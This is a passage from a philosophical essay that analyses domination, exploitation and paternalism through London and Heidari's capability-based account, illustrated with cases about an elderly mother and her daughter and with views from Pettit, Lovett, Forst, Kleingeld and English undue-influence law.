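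They explain what is wrong with such an offer by appealing to affiliation, one of the basic capabilities to which everyone is entitled. Affiliation includes being treated as an equal, which they argue requires fair terms. So an unfair deal leaves a person below the basic minimum, which would violate their first condition for permissible interactions. The idea is reasonable, but their formula doesn't capture it well, because an interaction violates the first condition only if it leaves someone with no way of living above the minimum, and an offer the borrower can turn down doesn't take any such way from her. The argument also shows only that the lender wrongs her, not that he dominates her.

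A better reply is that although she chose to borrow, he set the terms. We can test his control over them by varying what he asks for, as we varied where Rosa's daughter wanted her to live.

| Share of the gain the lender asks for | If nobody else will lend to her | If another lender would take 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | She accepts | She accepts |
| 50 | She accepts | She goes to the other lender |
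| 90 | She accepts | She goes to the other lender |
| 99 | She accepts | She goes to the other lender |
| 110 | She refuses | She goes to the other lender |

If the borrower has no other lender, she agrees to whatever the lender asks for, up to 100. He chooses the terms within that limit, and the more desperate she is, the higher the limit is. The hiker in the desert might hand over everything she owns, and the seller could ask for her vote or her silence as easily as for money. So when someone badly needs help and only one person can give it, an exploitative offer usually involves a good deal of control.

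We should also check whether the offer adds an option. In an example from Vrousalis, two people live off common land and have 5 each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other to work it all day. The owner, who does no work, now gets 100 and the worker gets 6, although they could have had 53 each. The worker has 1 more than before and may sign the contract willingly. But if we start before the enclosure, the owner first took away the worker's chance to support himself and then made him an offer, so the worker can no longer live without depending on anyone.

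The reply only partly rescues London and Heidari's claim. The rich man who sells his yacht too cheaply can keep it or find another buyer, so the person who cheats him of a fair price has no control over him. Vrousalis describes another case in which control seems doubtful. Charlotte is deeply in love with Werther and tries to impress him by giving away everything she has. He doesn't love her, but he is flattered, so he takes her gifts and does nothing to discourage her. Vrousalis says that Werther exploits her, even though her consent is free and informed. We can test whether he also dominates her by asking what she would do if he told her to keep her money. If she went on sending presents, her love would explain her behaviour better than his wishes would.

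London and Heidari could protect their claim by denying that freely accepted offers are ever exploitative. But they would then have to give up some of the cases that concern them, such as poorly paid workers who help develop AI systems, or platforms that profit from people's attention without coercing or deceiving them. It seems best to say that exploitation and domination often occur together, and to look for evidence of each separately.

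### What each verdict demands

There are four possible verdicts on a relationship, and they require different things of the stronger party.

| Domination? | Exploitation? | Case | What the stronger party should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An employer underpays his live-in cleaner, keeps her passport and decides whom she may see | Pay her what he owes, return the passport and stop running her life |
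| No | Yes | A firm pays people too little to label data for AI systems, but they can easily get the same job elsewhere | Offer better terms |
| Yes | No | A father supports his adult daughter generously and decides which church she attends and who her friends are | Let her decide, and make sure she can rely on his support if he disagrees |
| No | No | A man sells sandwiches at a fair price in a busy street | Carry on |

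The labelling firm might reply that hiring its workers can't be morally worse than hiring no one, since nobody would have blamed it for hiring no one and the workers are better off with the job. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. The claim is that dealing with someone can't be worse than not dealing with them if both sides benefit and consent, nobody else suffers, and the stronger party had a right to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who sell generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster, while others stay at home and sell nothing.

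Most philosophers who work on exploitation doubt the claim. Even so, the workers would be no better off if the firm dismissed them in response to criticism, so they can reasonably demand a better deal.

The father can't put things right by withdrawing his support either. His daughter goes to his church because she is afraid of losing that support, so cutting her off would carry out the threat that controls her.

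The employer has to return the cleaner's passport as well as raise her wages, because if he only raises her wages, he still decides whom she sees. If he only returns the passport, she can leave, but he still owes her for the years he underpaid her.

The stronger party can wrong someone without dominating or exploiting them. For example, an employer who refuses to hire a woman because of her race wrongs her by discriminating against her, even though he doesn't profit from her or control anything she does.

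## Telling domination from paternalism and legitimate influence

Suppose Rosa's daughter wants nothing for herself and insists on the sheltered housing only because she is afraid that her mother will fall at home and lie there all night. This would be paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for what the intervener takes to be that person's good. Kopelman (2004), in *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism*, adds that paternalists do this regardless of what the person prefers.

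London and Heidari regard justified paternalism as a form of assistance and unjustified paternalism as a form of domination. Both kinds of paternalist mean well, so we can't tell from the daughter's good intentions whether her paternalism is justified.

### When paternalism is justified

London and Heidari adapt an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train, but he is so absorbed in the conversation that he says goodbye and jumps on a downtown one. His friend follows him, grabs his hand and drags him off. He is upset until she explains that he was on the wrong train.

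They think paternalism towards a competent adult is justified if it meets four conditions. They take all but the last from Goldman.

- **Knowledge:** the intervener knows what the person would choose if they could make an informed, considered choice by their own values.
- **Ignorance:** the person doesn't know some fact that would lead them to choose it.
- **No chance to inform:** the intervener can't give them this information so that they can choose for themselves.
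- **Proportion:** the burdens that the intervention puts on the person don't outweigh the risks of missing out on that choice.

The friend on the platform meets all four conditions. She knows where he wants to go, he doesn't know which train he is on, the doors are about to close, and a tug on the hand is minor compared with a trip in the wrong direction. She would have failed the proportion condition if she had injured him or stopped the train from leaving.

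She would also have left him alone if he had wanted to go downtown. Her wish depends on his values, as in other cases of assistance, which is why London and Heidari can treat such a forceful act as help.

These conditions are hard to meet. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud live music and has ignored her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year if she doesn't wear earplugs. One night her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her from a concert. Fatima already knows about the danger, and Rob could have talked to her about it, so by London and Heidari's conditions he was wrong to hide the keys, even if she later goes deaf and regrets her choice. People who live together or regularly see each other nearly always have time to talk, so paternalism in families will usually fail the conditions for the same reason.

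Some philosophers think this is too strict. "Hard" paternalism overrides a choice even when the person makes it freely and knows the facts. Pope, in *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, argues that its benefits can justify it if it meets seven conditions. Fatima's case seems promising for this view because deafness is permanent and she can go to another concert. But keeping her from one concert would do little to protect her hearing. Rob would have to stop her every time for as long as she refused to wear earplugs, which would mean controlling a large part of her life.

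London and Heidari may have to accept some hard paternalism. They write that society can reasonably try to prohibit extremely dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, and that a ban for the climbers' own good has to meet the criteria for justified paternalism. But an experienced climber knows the danger, so the ban would fail the ignorance condition. London and Heidari would have to justify it in some other way, perhaps by the risk to rescuers.

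The ignorance condition is also a poor fit for the man who installs software to stop himself from sending messages when drunk. Once drunk, he may know all the relevant facts and not care about them. London and Heidari defend the software on the grounds that he chose it and it restricts him only briefly. A car that brakes when its driver is distracted fits the four conditions better, because the driver hasn't noticed the danger and there is no time to discuss it.

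We could reasonably widen the ignorance condition to cover anything that keeps a person from choosing by their considered values, such as drink or panic, but this would make the condition easier to abuse. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin worried about people who force someone to do something and claim that it is what he "really" wants. A gambler's family, for instance, might force him to stop and say that his true self had agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Berlin accepted that coercing someone for his own good might sometimes benefit him. He objected to pretending that it wasn't coercion. The friend on the platform should likewise admit that she interfered and explain why.

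### The monitor and the parent who prefers privacy

London and Heidari's main example of unjustified paternalism is a monitoring system that someone buys out of concern for another person's health and safety. The system reports key events to the buyer. Suppose a son installs one in his mother's home, and she would rather risk a fall than have him know when she gets up and who visits her. The scores below are invented.

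| Arrangement | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 3 | 9 |
| An alarm that she presses herself | 6 | 8 |
| The monitor | 8 | 2 |

None of these three arrangements outranks another, so if she cares about both goals, all three are among her best available lives and the choice is hers. The son puts safety first. If he makes her keep the monitor, he takes away the other two and leaves her no option with as much privacy. This breaks London and Heidari's condition protecting a person's best available lives.

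He also fails their conditions for justified paternalism. Either he wrongly thinks she would choose the monitor on reflection, and has misjudged her values, or he knows she wouldn't and is overriding them. She knows that old people fall, and if he thinks she underestimates the risk, he can show her the figures. Even if he has noticed something she hasn't, such as her starting to black out at night, he should tell her and let her decide.

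London and Heidari count this as domination because the mother now lives by her son's idea of a good life for her. He wants her to be safe for her own sake, but his ranking of safety and privacy still determines how she lives. She may go along with it because she depends on him for other things, or because he hasn't told her everything the system records.

It is less clear whether the monitor alone makes the relationship one of domination. Rob hid Fatima's keys once but may have no lasting control over what she does. We can test whether the son has such control over his mother by imagining that he read that old people do better when they take a few risks, so he removed the monitor and told her to start going out alone at night. If she did that too, whether or not she wanted to, he would be dominating her. If she laughed at him, he would have wronged her over the monitor without controlling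 the rest of her life.

A person's eventual agreement doesn't always show that the paternalist was right. Kopelman discusses Dax Cowart, who suffered second- and third-degree burns over 67% of his body in a gas explosion. Doctors in the burn unit treated him even though he refused. Two psychiatrists found him capable of making his own decisions, and surgeons would not operate without consent from him or a court-appointed surrogate. He eventually agreed to surgery, but said he did so because it seemed the fastest way out of the hospital and back to controlling his own life. His consent is therefore poor evidence that he had come to share his doctors' priorities. Kopelman would let doctors override a patient only if the patient lacks the competence to decide or threatens others.

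### Deciding for someone who can't decide

When someone can't make their own decisions, for example because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia, somebody else has to choose for them. Under the standard of substituted judgment, this proxy uses the goals and values the person expressed to try to make the decision they would have made if they could understand their situation and options. London and Heidari trace the standard to English law as early as 1860.

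Suppose Rosa develops dementia and can no longer weigh up where to live. Her daughter wants to put her in a nursing home with a locked door and an excellent safety record. But Rosa said for decades that she would rather fall in her own garden than be safe indoors. Under substituted judgment, the daughter should look for a place where Rosa can go outside, even if she thinks her mother is mistaken.

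A proxy has almost complete power over where a person lives and what happens to them each day. But if she follows the standard of substituted judgment, her decisions depend on the person's values, not her own. London and Heidari cite the wide support for this standard as evidence that important decisions about a person should follow that person's conception of the good.

Critics, including Rebecca Dresser and John Robertson, object that proxies often can't know what someone would want in circumstances they never discussed. This is a serious practical problem. If the daughter feels certain about 100 such decisions and is right about 70, she still imposes 30 choices that Rosa would have rejected. She can reduce that number by asking Rosa's friends, reading old letters and explaining her decisions to Rosa's son. The objection is a weaker reason to ignore what we do know about a person. If someone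 never formed considered values, a proxy has nothing to reconstruct and has to ask what would be good for that person instead.

### Why domination needs a test of legitimacy

Many people influence us without claiming to act only for our good. A teacher assigns an essay, an employer sets the shifts, and a parliament lowers the speed limit from 60 to 50. Most drivers will then slow down, including those who would rather drive fast, and they would probably have sped up if parliament had raised the limit. Under a literal reading of London and Heidari's definition, lawmakers might be dominating everyone on the road.

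They presumably don't intend this, since they are concerned with whether the influence is legitimate, but they give no test of legitimacy. The closest they come is a footnote saying that prison officials who coerce inmates may do no wrong if the prison conforms to principles of justice, because the officials then have a prior right to impose the restrictions. This seems correct, but it doesn't explain how anyone acquires such a right. Philip Pettit, Frank Lovett and Rainer Forst each suggest an answer in their theories of domination.

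### Control by the people affected

Pettit thinks power is acceptable if the people subject to it control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can then keep her from drinking tonight, but he would be following her instructions. A patient has similar control over a surgeon who operates only with her consent and stops if she withdraws it.

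The test is easy to apply to two people. When Rosa tells her daughter to stop managing her bank account, Rosa controls that power if her daughter hands back the card, but not if her daughter says she will think about it.

The requirement of control is much harder to apply to a state. In a country with 40 million voters, one citizen's vote will almost never decide anything. She has to pay a tax even if she voted against it, and she can't take back the government's powers the way Andrea can take back her keys. If freedom from domination requires control over the state, no ordinary citizen seems to have that freedom.

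Pettit answers that citizens should have an equal share in controlling the state. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that saying people should be content with a fair share of control relies on a moral idea of fairness, which Pettit wanted to keep out of his definition of domination. An equal share may also be worth very little, since a group that makes up 30% of the voters can have its full share and still lose every vote to the other 70%.

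Pettit and other neorepublicans therefore also want citizens to be able to contest decisions. Officials must give reasons that people can debate in public, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and impartial bodies must hear the objections. This is the more convincing reply. The citizen still can't control the state or abolish the tax, but no official can make her do whatever he likes. A tax inspector who wanted something from her in particular, such as a bribe or her silence, would have to defend the demand before someone he doesn't control.

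Thomas Simpson suggests that citizens can also check a government without any organisation, since they may all take to the streets at once if provoked. He thinks this causes trouble for Pettit's view, because a class of students could also turn on their professor without warning, and it would be absurd to say that every class dominates its professor. Lovett replies that it matters whether people can count on one another. A student who charges at the lectern has no reason to expect the others to join in, but diners in an expensive restaurant can expect the staff and one another to help remove a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet. By the same reasoning, the threat of protest gives citizens power over their government only if each of them can expect others to turn up.

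### Constraint by known and enforced rules

In his earlier work, Lovett held that power dominates people when effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about don't reliably constrain it. He doesn't think the people affected need to control the power themselves. His account explains why a central bank can have wide discretion over interest rates without dominating borrowers, as long as it has to answer for how it pursues a publicly known goal. It also explains why employees are better off when a manager can dismiss them only for listed reasons and a tribunal enforces the list, since they no longer have to worry about the manager's moods.

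Lovett imagines a society in which one group has unlimited power over the others. The weaker groups can't challenge this, so they ask only that the rulers write down their own privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rulers agree, since the rules will favour them. Lovett thinks this reduces domination, and it is hard to disagree, because someone who knows that her neighbour may put her in the stocks but not whip her is safer than someone whose neighbour may do as he pleases.

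He went further and accepted that apartheid in South Africa, or racial segregation in the American South, might not have been domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. He said such a regime would still be oppressive, but we should explain what is wrong with it by pointing to evils other than domination. This position is consistent, but few people would accept a theory under which apartheid might not count as domination.

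London and Heidari's definition shows what the theory misses. Under a strictly administered apartheid, no official could decide on a whim where a black family lived. But if the white legislature redrew the map, the family would have to move, whatever they valued. The rules limit the officials' power over the family but not the legislators'. Christopher McCammon calls power "deliberatively isolated" when the only check on it is the powerful party's own sense of what should be done, and a whole group can be isolated in this way when only its members have a say in the rules.

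Lovett's later view is easier to defend. In 2022 he suggested that any public constraint on people's ability to frustrate one another's choices might reduce domination. If so, strict rules would have made apartheid less dominating than lawless apartheid, but not necessarily free of domination.

The same problem arises in a family. Suppose Rosa moves in with her daughter, who pins a list of house rules to the fridge: no visitors after six, no phone calls at meals, lights out at ten. The daughter never breaks the rules or adds to them without notice. Rosa can plan her day and doesn't have to fear sudden outbursts, so she is better off than she would be living with someone unpredictable. But she had no say in the rules, and her daughter can still change how Rosa spends her evenings by changing the list.

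### A right to demand and give reasons

Forst defines power as the ability to get someone to think or do something they otherwise wouldn't, and he argues that it works by giving them reasons. A robber's gun gives his victim a reason to hand over her wallet. A teacher who shows a student a new way to solve a maths problem also has this power, as does a friend who gently persuades us. Power becomes domination when someone denies others their right to take part, as free equals, in giving and receiving justifications. Forst describes a dominator as sealing off the space of reasons. A gangster who uses violence to extort money from a shopkeeper does this, because her objections make no difference to what she has to pay.

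This test works well for influence within an institution. A good teacher can mark an essay down without dominating the student, as long as he explains the mark and would change it if she showed that he had misread the essay. The house rules on the fridge fail the test if Rosa's daughter answers every question about them with "because it's my house".

The hardest case for Forst is a person who accepts a justification only because others have trained her to. Suppose a woman's family and church have taught her since childhood that wives owe their husbands obedience. Her husband gives this as his reason for deciding whom she sees, and she thinks it is a good reason. If legitimacy only required that people exchange reasons and agree, his power over her would be legitimate. Michael Thompson similarly describes the most effective domination as working through norms that people have absorbed so deeply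 that they regard the power over them as legitimate.

Forst can reply that her agreement isn't enough. People have a right to *adequate* justifications and to take part in the exchange as equals. A reason that assumes she ranks below her husband denies her this equality. If her husband has also kept her away from anyone who might disagree, he has sealed off the space of reasons without violence.

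The reply deals with this case, but only if the judge assesses the reason as well as the woman's response to it. Assessing the reason is harder when it applies to everyone alike. A religious commune may teach all its children that adults must hand over their wages to the community, and a member who grew up there may sincerely agree. We can ask whether she has met people who think otherwise, and what happens to members who question the rule or keep some of their pay. Her agreement counts for little if members who object suffer for it, but if they don't, she may simply be following her religion. As with adaptive preferences generally, an outsider who dismisses her agreement too quickly risks deciding for her.

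The table applies the three tests to several kinds of power.

| Power | Do the people affected control it? | Do known, enforced rules limit it? | Must the holder justify it to them as equals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon who needs the patient's informed consent and can lose his licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager who can dismiss staff without giving a reason | No | No | No |
| House rules that the daughter wrote alone | No | Yes | No |
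| Apartheid administered strictly by rule | No | Yes | No |
| A tax that one citizen voted against | Only in small part | Yes | Yes, if officials must answer objections |

Pettit's test seems best for a relationship between two people, because it is easy to find out whether one can make the other stop. No one person can have that kind of control over a large institution, so there we should look for enforced rules and for officials who have to answer objections. Rules alone are not enough, since apartheid had enforced rules too. Forst's test is most useful when a person seems content, because a judge learns nothing by asking only whether she wants the power to stop.

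### Whether to define domination as wrong

Philosophers call a definition of domination moralized if applying it requires first deciding what is right or wrong. For example, if domination is the power to violate human rights, we need to know what human rights people have before we can identify it. A neutral definition avoids this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to defining plagiarism as passing off someone else's academic work as your own. We can identify plagiarism by that definition without mentioning morality, even if we think plagiarism is always wrong.

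London and Heidari define domination in neutral terms, since whether Rosa does what her daughter wants regardless of her own values is mostly a question of fact. But they also call domination undue influence and count paternalism as domination only when it is unjustified. Applying the words "undue" and "unjustified" requires a moral judgement.

A moralized definition has the advantage of not counting fair taxes and speed limits as domination. It can also distinguish a slave owner who tortures an enslaved woman from an enslaved woman who overpowers her owner and tortures him. Both may act wrongly, but the owner can do so unpunished, while she risks terrible retribution. Some theories therefore define domination roughly as the power to wrong someone with impunity.

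The main drawback is that people who disagree about morality will also disagree about who is dominated. The son thinks the monitor is justified and his mother doesn't, so they would have to settle that before they could say whether he dominates her. She also couldn't use domination to explain why the monitor is wrong, because wrongness would be part of the definition of domination.

Attempts to find a moral standard that everyone accepts have met objections. Samuel Arnold and John Harris say that power should track the common good of citizens. But people disagree about what that is, and those who lose the argument will feel that others are imposing their will on them. M. Victoria Costa proposes relying on what common sense regards as wrong. Marxists would object that powerful people may have shaped common sense to suit themselves. In a society where nearly everyone thinks a husband should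 control his wife's money, a judge who followed common sense would see nothing wrong with this.

A neutral definition has the opposite problem. It counts all control as domination, so finding domination doesn't yet show that anybody has done wrong. But most people hear the word as an accusation, and they may stop taking it seriously if it covers every tax inspector and prison officer.

It seems best for a judge to establish the control in neutral terms, then decide separately whether it is legitimate. London and Heidari treat coercion this way when they say that prison officials coerce inmates but may be entitled to. The son and his mother could agree that she keeps the monitor only because he wants it, and that she would have kept anything else he installed. They could then argue about whether he had any right to insist. The same approach lets us criticise particular uses of a power that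 is legitimate overall. An officer has the same control over an inmate when he makes her wash his car as when he locks her cell at night, but the court that sentenced her gave him no right to use that control to get his car washed.

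## Judging how serious the wrong is and what would end it

A daughter who steers her mother into a slightly worse flat does less harm than one who keeps her mother in a locked room, even if both have complete control over where their mothers live. To judge how serious a case of domination is, we need to know what the person has lost. London and Heidari give two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet, and we can also use them to roughly measure the loss.

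### Keeping a life above the basic minimum

London and Heidari use Martha Nussbaum's list of ten basic capabilities that people need for any plan of life: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses, imagination and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. Everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each.

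In the model, *r*(*b*) rates how much of each basic capability a way of living *b* provides, and *θ* lists the minimums. A person's real freedom, *Q*\*, is the set of available lives that meet every minimum:

$$Q_i^{*} = \{\, b \in Q_i : r(b) \succeq \theta_i \,\}$$

The sign ⪰ means "at least as good on every item". If a person has at least one such life before an interaction, she must still have one afterwards (the prime marks the later situation):

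$$Q_i^{*\prime} \neq \varnothing$$

The ratings don't depend on what the person values. The table gives invented ratings for Rosa's five homes on three of the ten capabilities, with a minimum of 4 for each.

| Option | Health | Affiliation | Control over surroundings | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: her own house | 5 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| B: a flat in her daughter's street | 6 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
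| C: sheltered housing | 8 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| D: a room in her daughter's house | 7 | 8 | 3 | No |
| E: a cottage on the coast | 3 | 4 | 9 | No |

Rosa's daughter could take away the house and the flat without breaking this condition, because the sheltered housing would remain. She would break it if she took that away too. London and Heidari deliberately make the condition weak because it is meant to protect only a minimum. Breaking it is a serious wrong, and they follow Nussbaum in treating it as a violation of a human right.

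Living in the room in her daughter's house is one of the best lives for Rosa by her own values, although it gives her too little control over her surroundings. If she chooses it while A, B and C are open to her, nobody has broken the condition. London and Heidari compare her to someone who could take time off but works long hours because he loves his job. The case would be different if he could not take time off.

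The minimums are the same for rich and poor people and in every society, but they vary with personal characteristics. Someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the level of control that others can, so her minimum is lower in the model. This could be unfair when domination caused the disability. A carer who has kept a woman in bed until she can barely walk shouldn't be able to argue that he now owes her less. It seems best to set her minimum by what she could do before he gained control.

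The condition also doesn't cover people whose lives weren't above the minimum to begin with. London and Heidari say only that others must at least not reduce these people's basic capabilities further.

### Keeping the best available lives

The other condition uses the person's own values. For every life in *M* before the interaction, the person must still be able to reach one that is at least as good on all of her goals:

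$$\forall b \in M(Q_i, v_i)\;\; \exists b' \in Q_i' : \; v_i(b') \succeq v_i(b)$$

Rosa's best available lives were A (9 for independence, 3 for closeness to family), B (6 and 7) and D (3 and 9). The table shows how three changes would affect them.

| Change | Can Rosa still match A, B and D? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing E, the cottage | Yes, because all three remain | Passes |
| Removing A, the house | No, because nothing else scores 9 for independence | Fails |
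| Replacing B with F, a flat that scores 7 and 8 | Yes, because F is better than B on both goals | Passes |

Counting Rosa's best lives would give different results. Once the house is gone, nothing outranks the cottage, so the cottage joins B and D among her best lives. She still has three, but she has lost the most independent one.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an interaction is permissible. If Rosa's daughter cancels the first flat and arranges the second without asking, she may have misjudged the scores or forgotten that Rosa wants a garden.

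The condition is also strict about trade-offs. Suppose the daughter replaced the house with a bungalow that scored 8 for independence and 9 for closeness. Rosa would lose one point of independence and gain six of closeness, which many people would gladly accept. The change would still fail the condition, because none of Rosa's remaining options would match the house on independence. This is reasonable when somebody imposes the change, since only Rosa can say whether the trade is worth it, and her daughter can let her decide by offering the bungalow while keeping the house available.

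In other cases the condition seems too strict. If a stranger rents the flat before Rosa does, he takes away one of the best lives open to her, but he hasn't wronged her. A failed test therefore shows that Rosa has lost something important, but we still have to ask who caused the loss and whether they were entitled to cause it.

The size of the loss depends on which options remain. If Rosa loses only the flat, she can move to the sheltered housing, which is one point worse on each goal. If she loses the sheltered housing too, she has no compromise left and must give up most of her independence or most of her closeness to her family. How long the loss lasts also matters, though the formulas don't measure it. Rosa can leave a monthly tenancy, but she probably can't buy back a house once her daughter has sold it.

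### Three cases that pass both tests

Both conditions compare the options a person has before and after an interaction, so they can miss domination that doesn't change those options. Suppose Rosa's daughter uses guilt to get her to move into the sheltered housing. Rosa could still have chosen any of the other homes, so both conditions hold, yet she ends up somewhere that serves both of her goals less well than the flat would. The daughter's reproaches may not even count as an interaction in London and Heidari's sense, because they leave Rosa's resources, characteristics and social conditions unchanged.

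A daughter who has great power over her mother but never uses it also passes. This matters less, because unused power is probably not domination in London and Heidari's sense. But it means Rosa can't learn from the conditions that she is at her daughter's mercy.

The hardest case is the one in which the daughter spends two years persuading Rosa that independence is selfish. Once Rosa cares only about closeness, her daughter could sell the house and turn down the flat without breaking the best-lives condition, as judged by Rosa's new values. Both acts break it if judged by her old values, because nothing matches the house or the flat. The formula doesn't specify whether to use her old values or her new ones.

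London and Heidari claim that only insignificant choices escape both conditions. This is roughly right when the dominating agent restricts the person's options, because a restriction that leaves her a life above the minimum and a match for each of her best lives takes little from her. But the case of the daughter who uses guilt seems to be a counterexample, because she restricts no options and the choice of where to live is significant.

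They could reply that the best-lives condition should cover more than the formula does, since they introduce it by saying that it is disrespectful to inhibit a person's ability to choose among her best lives. If guilt would get Rosa into the sheltered housing whatever she valued, perhaps the flat is no longer open to her in the relevant sense. This reading gives the right result, but to apply it we would first have to establish that Rosa complies regardless of her values. The definition of domination already requires us to establish that, so the condition would no longer be a separate test.

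### Using a person merely as a means

London and Heidari also say that a dominating agent reduces a person to an instrument for its own ends. This could explain why the guilt and the two years of persuasion are wrong even though Rosa kept all her options at the time.

The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote that we must use humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Using people is often fine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out, waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food. Kant's example of the wrong kind of use is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender doesn't know what the borrower is really doing, so he can't agree to it.

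This suggests that the difference lies in consent, but it is hard to say what kind. In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, Kleingeld (2020) discusses four answers and finds a problem with each.

| On this view, we use someone merely as a means if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| they haven't actually consented | A genocidal dictator subjects people to deadly experiments, and one victim happens to agree because he thinks the results will save many lives. It is odd to say that she uses everyone except him merely as a means. |
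| they couldn't rationally consent | We could push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, since he could rationally agree to die for them. |
| the nature of the act makes consent impossible | The view leaves out a surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs, because a very altruistic man could agree to that. |
| they couldn't agree to the principle we act on | The view includes someone who refuses to save a drowning man, although he isn't using the man at all. |

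Kleingeld's own account depends on how the agent reasons. We use someone merely as a means if we use them for our ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent to being used in that way. The dictator would have experimented on the willing victim even if he had refused, so his consent doesn't excuse her.

This test nearly reverses London and Heidari's definition. They ask whether Rosa would do what her daughter wanted even if Rosa's values were different, while Kleingeld asks whether the daughter would go ahead even if Rosa refused. The daughter who spent two years changing Rosa's values fails Kleingeld's test, even though Rosa eventually agreed, because she treated each refusal as an obstacle. The daughter who raises the subject every evening until Rosa gives in fails for the same reason. But a daughter who never uses her power passes, because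 she isn't using Rosa.

Kleingeld requires genuine consent, which rules out consent obtained by deception or manipulation. If Rosa agrees after a single tearful conversation, we have to decide whether her daughter manipulated her or just told her something important. That depends on what counts as manipulation, which is disputed.

Using a person without their consent isn't always wrong, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who positions herself so that another person blocks the sun from her eyes. She hasn't asked, but it seems absurd to object. In a more serious example, a doctor enrols an unconscious patient in a study because the experimental treatment is his only chance of survival.

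Consent is not always enough, either. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and accepts it, and he would have left her alone if she had refused. Kleingeld can answer that, for Kant, nobody should agree to be used in certain ways, including as a slave, and that anyone who proposes such a use has to take this into account. This answer deals with the example, but it relies on a moral standard other than consent.

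Paternalism also doesn't fit well with the idea of using someone as an instrument. A son who makes his mother keep a monitor for her own safety overrides her choice, but he doesn't seem to be using her. Kleingeld makes a similar point about a bystander who resuscitates an unconscious jogger, since he is trying to save her life and isn't using her as a means to some other end. If unjustified paternalism is a form of domination, as London and Heidari hold, then not all domination is using someone merely as a means. Their broader complaint, that the dominating agent doesn't respect the person as the subject of her own life, also applies to the son.

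This complaint can apply even when the person loses nothing. The encyclopedia describes a salesman who threatens to tell the whole office that his manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads, so she assumes he is joking and hands them over. Some philosophers think he has wronged her without harming her, and others think he has only revealed a bad attitude. Anyone judging how serious the wrong is should therefore assess the loss and the disrespect separately, because the salesman showed great contempt without causing any loss, and an anxious son acting out of love may do serious damage.

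### Matching the remedy to the source of power

To end domination, we have to weaken whatever makes the person comply. The table suggests a remedy for each source of the daughter's power.

| Source of power | Remedy | What this could mean for Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A source that the agent doesn't control | Her post and bank statements come straight to her, and friends visit her alone |
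| Circumstances | A cheaper way to leave | She has her own bank card, a grocery delivery and the number of a taxi firm |
| Emotion, habit and presentation | Limits on how the agent can present a choice | She can cancel any tenancy within a month, and staying put is the default |
| Authority that somebody has to hold | Clear rules and a right to contest decisions | Her daughter shows the accounts to Rosa's son, who can overrule her if Rosa objects |

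A remedy may do nothing if it doesn't address why the person gives in. A taxi won't help Rosa refuse if she gives in out of guilt, and an honest description of the flat won't help if she gives in because nobody else will do her shopping.

Removing one source may not be enough when the agent has several. Suppose the daughter can use deception, dependence or guilt, and each would work 70% of the time, independently of the others. With all three, the chance that at least one works is

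$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973.$$

If Rosa starts reading her own post and deception no longer works, the chance only falls to 91%. If she also arranges her own shopping, it falls to 70%. In reality the methods probably aren't independent, since someone who relies on her daughter for everything may also feel guiltier about disappointing her. Relying on her daughter less could then reduce the guilt too.

Even if the daughter promised to behave better, neorepublicans would still want outside checks on her power. According to the encyclopedia's entry on domination, Melvin Rogers argues that this view gives too little weight to character. He draws on Black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, who opposed slavery and racial hierarchy. On his reading, they wanted legal reform but also a change in how white Americans valued Black people, because a society can change its laws and still treat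 a group as inferior. Both views seem right about different things. Outside checks protect Rosa if her daughter's good intentions don't last, but if her daughter still thinks that old people's wishes don't matter, she will look for ways around the checks.

A remedy is harder to find when the daughter has changed Rosa's values. Rosa may not want her own bank card, and forcing independence on her would also override her wishes. Her family can still keep the house for a year, help her see old friends, and make sure she can go back.

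We can check whether a remedy has worked by waiting until Rosa and her daughter next want different things and seeing what Rosa does. Even if Rosa now decides for herself, her earlier losses remain. If her daughter has sold the house, the daughter owes her something that would serve both of Rosa's goals at least as well as the house did, or as nearly as possible.

### Undue influence in contracts and gifts

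London and Heidari call domination a form of undue influence. The phrase also has a narrower legal meaning. In English law, a court can set aside a contract or gift that one person obtained through undue influence over another.

A person can establish this in two ways. She can prove directly that the other party put improper pressure on her, or she can show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation, as when an old woman gives her house to her carer. If she takes the second route, the other party then has to show that she acted freely, often by proving that she had independent advice. Courts presume that a solicitor has influence over a client and a doctor over a patient, but not that an adult daughter has influence over her mother, so Rosa would have to prove that she relied on her daughter.

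In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given her property to its head. The sisterhood's rules forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. The judges didn't think the head had acted for personal gain, but they held that the woman could have recovered what remained of her property if she had sued promptly. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood before suing.

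The doctrine of undue influence suits domination well in some ways. It doesn't depend on who profits, and under it a person can agree to something without agreeing freely. It also doesn't always require proof of harm. The House of Lords held in *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1993) that someone who proves actual undue influence doesn't have to show that the transaction was bad for her.

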